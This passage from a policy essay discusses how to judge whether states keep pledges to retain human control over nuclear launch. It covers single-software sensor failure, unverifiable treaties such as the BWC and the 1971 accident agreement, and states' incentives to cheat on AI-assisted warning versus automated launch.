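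A warning that depends on only one source is another sign that a commitment may not be kept. If two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day only once in 100 million days. But if a single program interprets the data from both, and it causes a false alarm on one day in 10,000, the combined false-alarm rate is about one in 10,000. The state can still truthfully report two sensors, so the reporting form must also cover the software that interprets their data.

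Public budgets and strategies provide weaker clues. A military that rewards fast AI adoption and merges its nuclear and conventional networks may be weakening its own pledge. The American evidence is mixed. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses at the Pentagon, although work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command continued.

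### The value of a pledge that nobody can verify

Some experts think the existing pledges mean little because states gave up nothing by making them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because handing the launch decision to a machine was "something they would never have considered anyway". This is probably true of most leaders in calm times, but it is less convincing as a general rule because Soviet planners at least explored a fully automatic trigger.

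Unverified promises have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after joining it. In 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without agreed checks. The United States removed thousands of weapons within a few years. Russia also withdrew many, though Washington has long complained that it did not complete the withdrawals it had promised.

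Whether a state would break a commitment to human control depends partly on what it could gain from a secret automatic system. In the earlier example of two rivals, automatic retaliation was worth 150 to each and carried an accident risk of 100. Much of that benefit comes from the rival knowing that retaliation is certain. If secrecy cut the benefit to 80, a state that cheated would be 20 worse off, so it would have reason to keep its commitment even without inspections. Secrecy removes one of the main motives for building such a system, though deterrence is evidently not the only one, since the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

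A state benefits from AI that speeds up warning or planning whether or not anyone else knows about it. It therefore has more reason to cheat on limits on this AI than on limits on automated launch, and outsiders are less likely to notice. This makes reports and expert exchanges more necessary for the parts of a commitment that cover informing a leader than for the part that covers launch.

Cheating on the pledge would also harm other states less than cheating on a disarmament treaty. A country that cuts its arsenal while its rival secretly keeps weapons ends up weaker, but a country that keeps people in charge of its launches gives up little if its rival secretly automates its own. It would have faced the danger of the rival's mistakes even without the pledge. The main risk is that governments treat the pledge as a reason to stop working on hotlines and longer decision times.

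A nuclear-weapon state may still reply that it accepts only verifiable commitments. American policy in 2022 made mutually verifiable arms control a goal, as Fujimoto and Benz note. But the 1971 agreement on accidental war binds Washington and Moscow without inspections. A delegation can cite that agreement, ask for the pledge now and present the reporting form as the next step.
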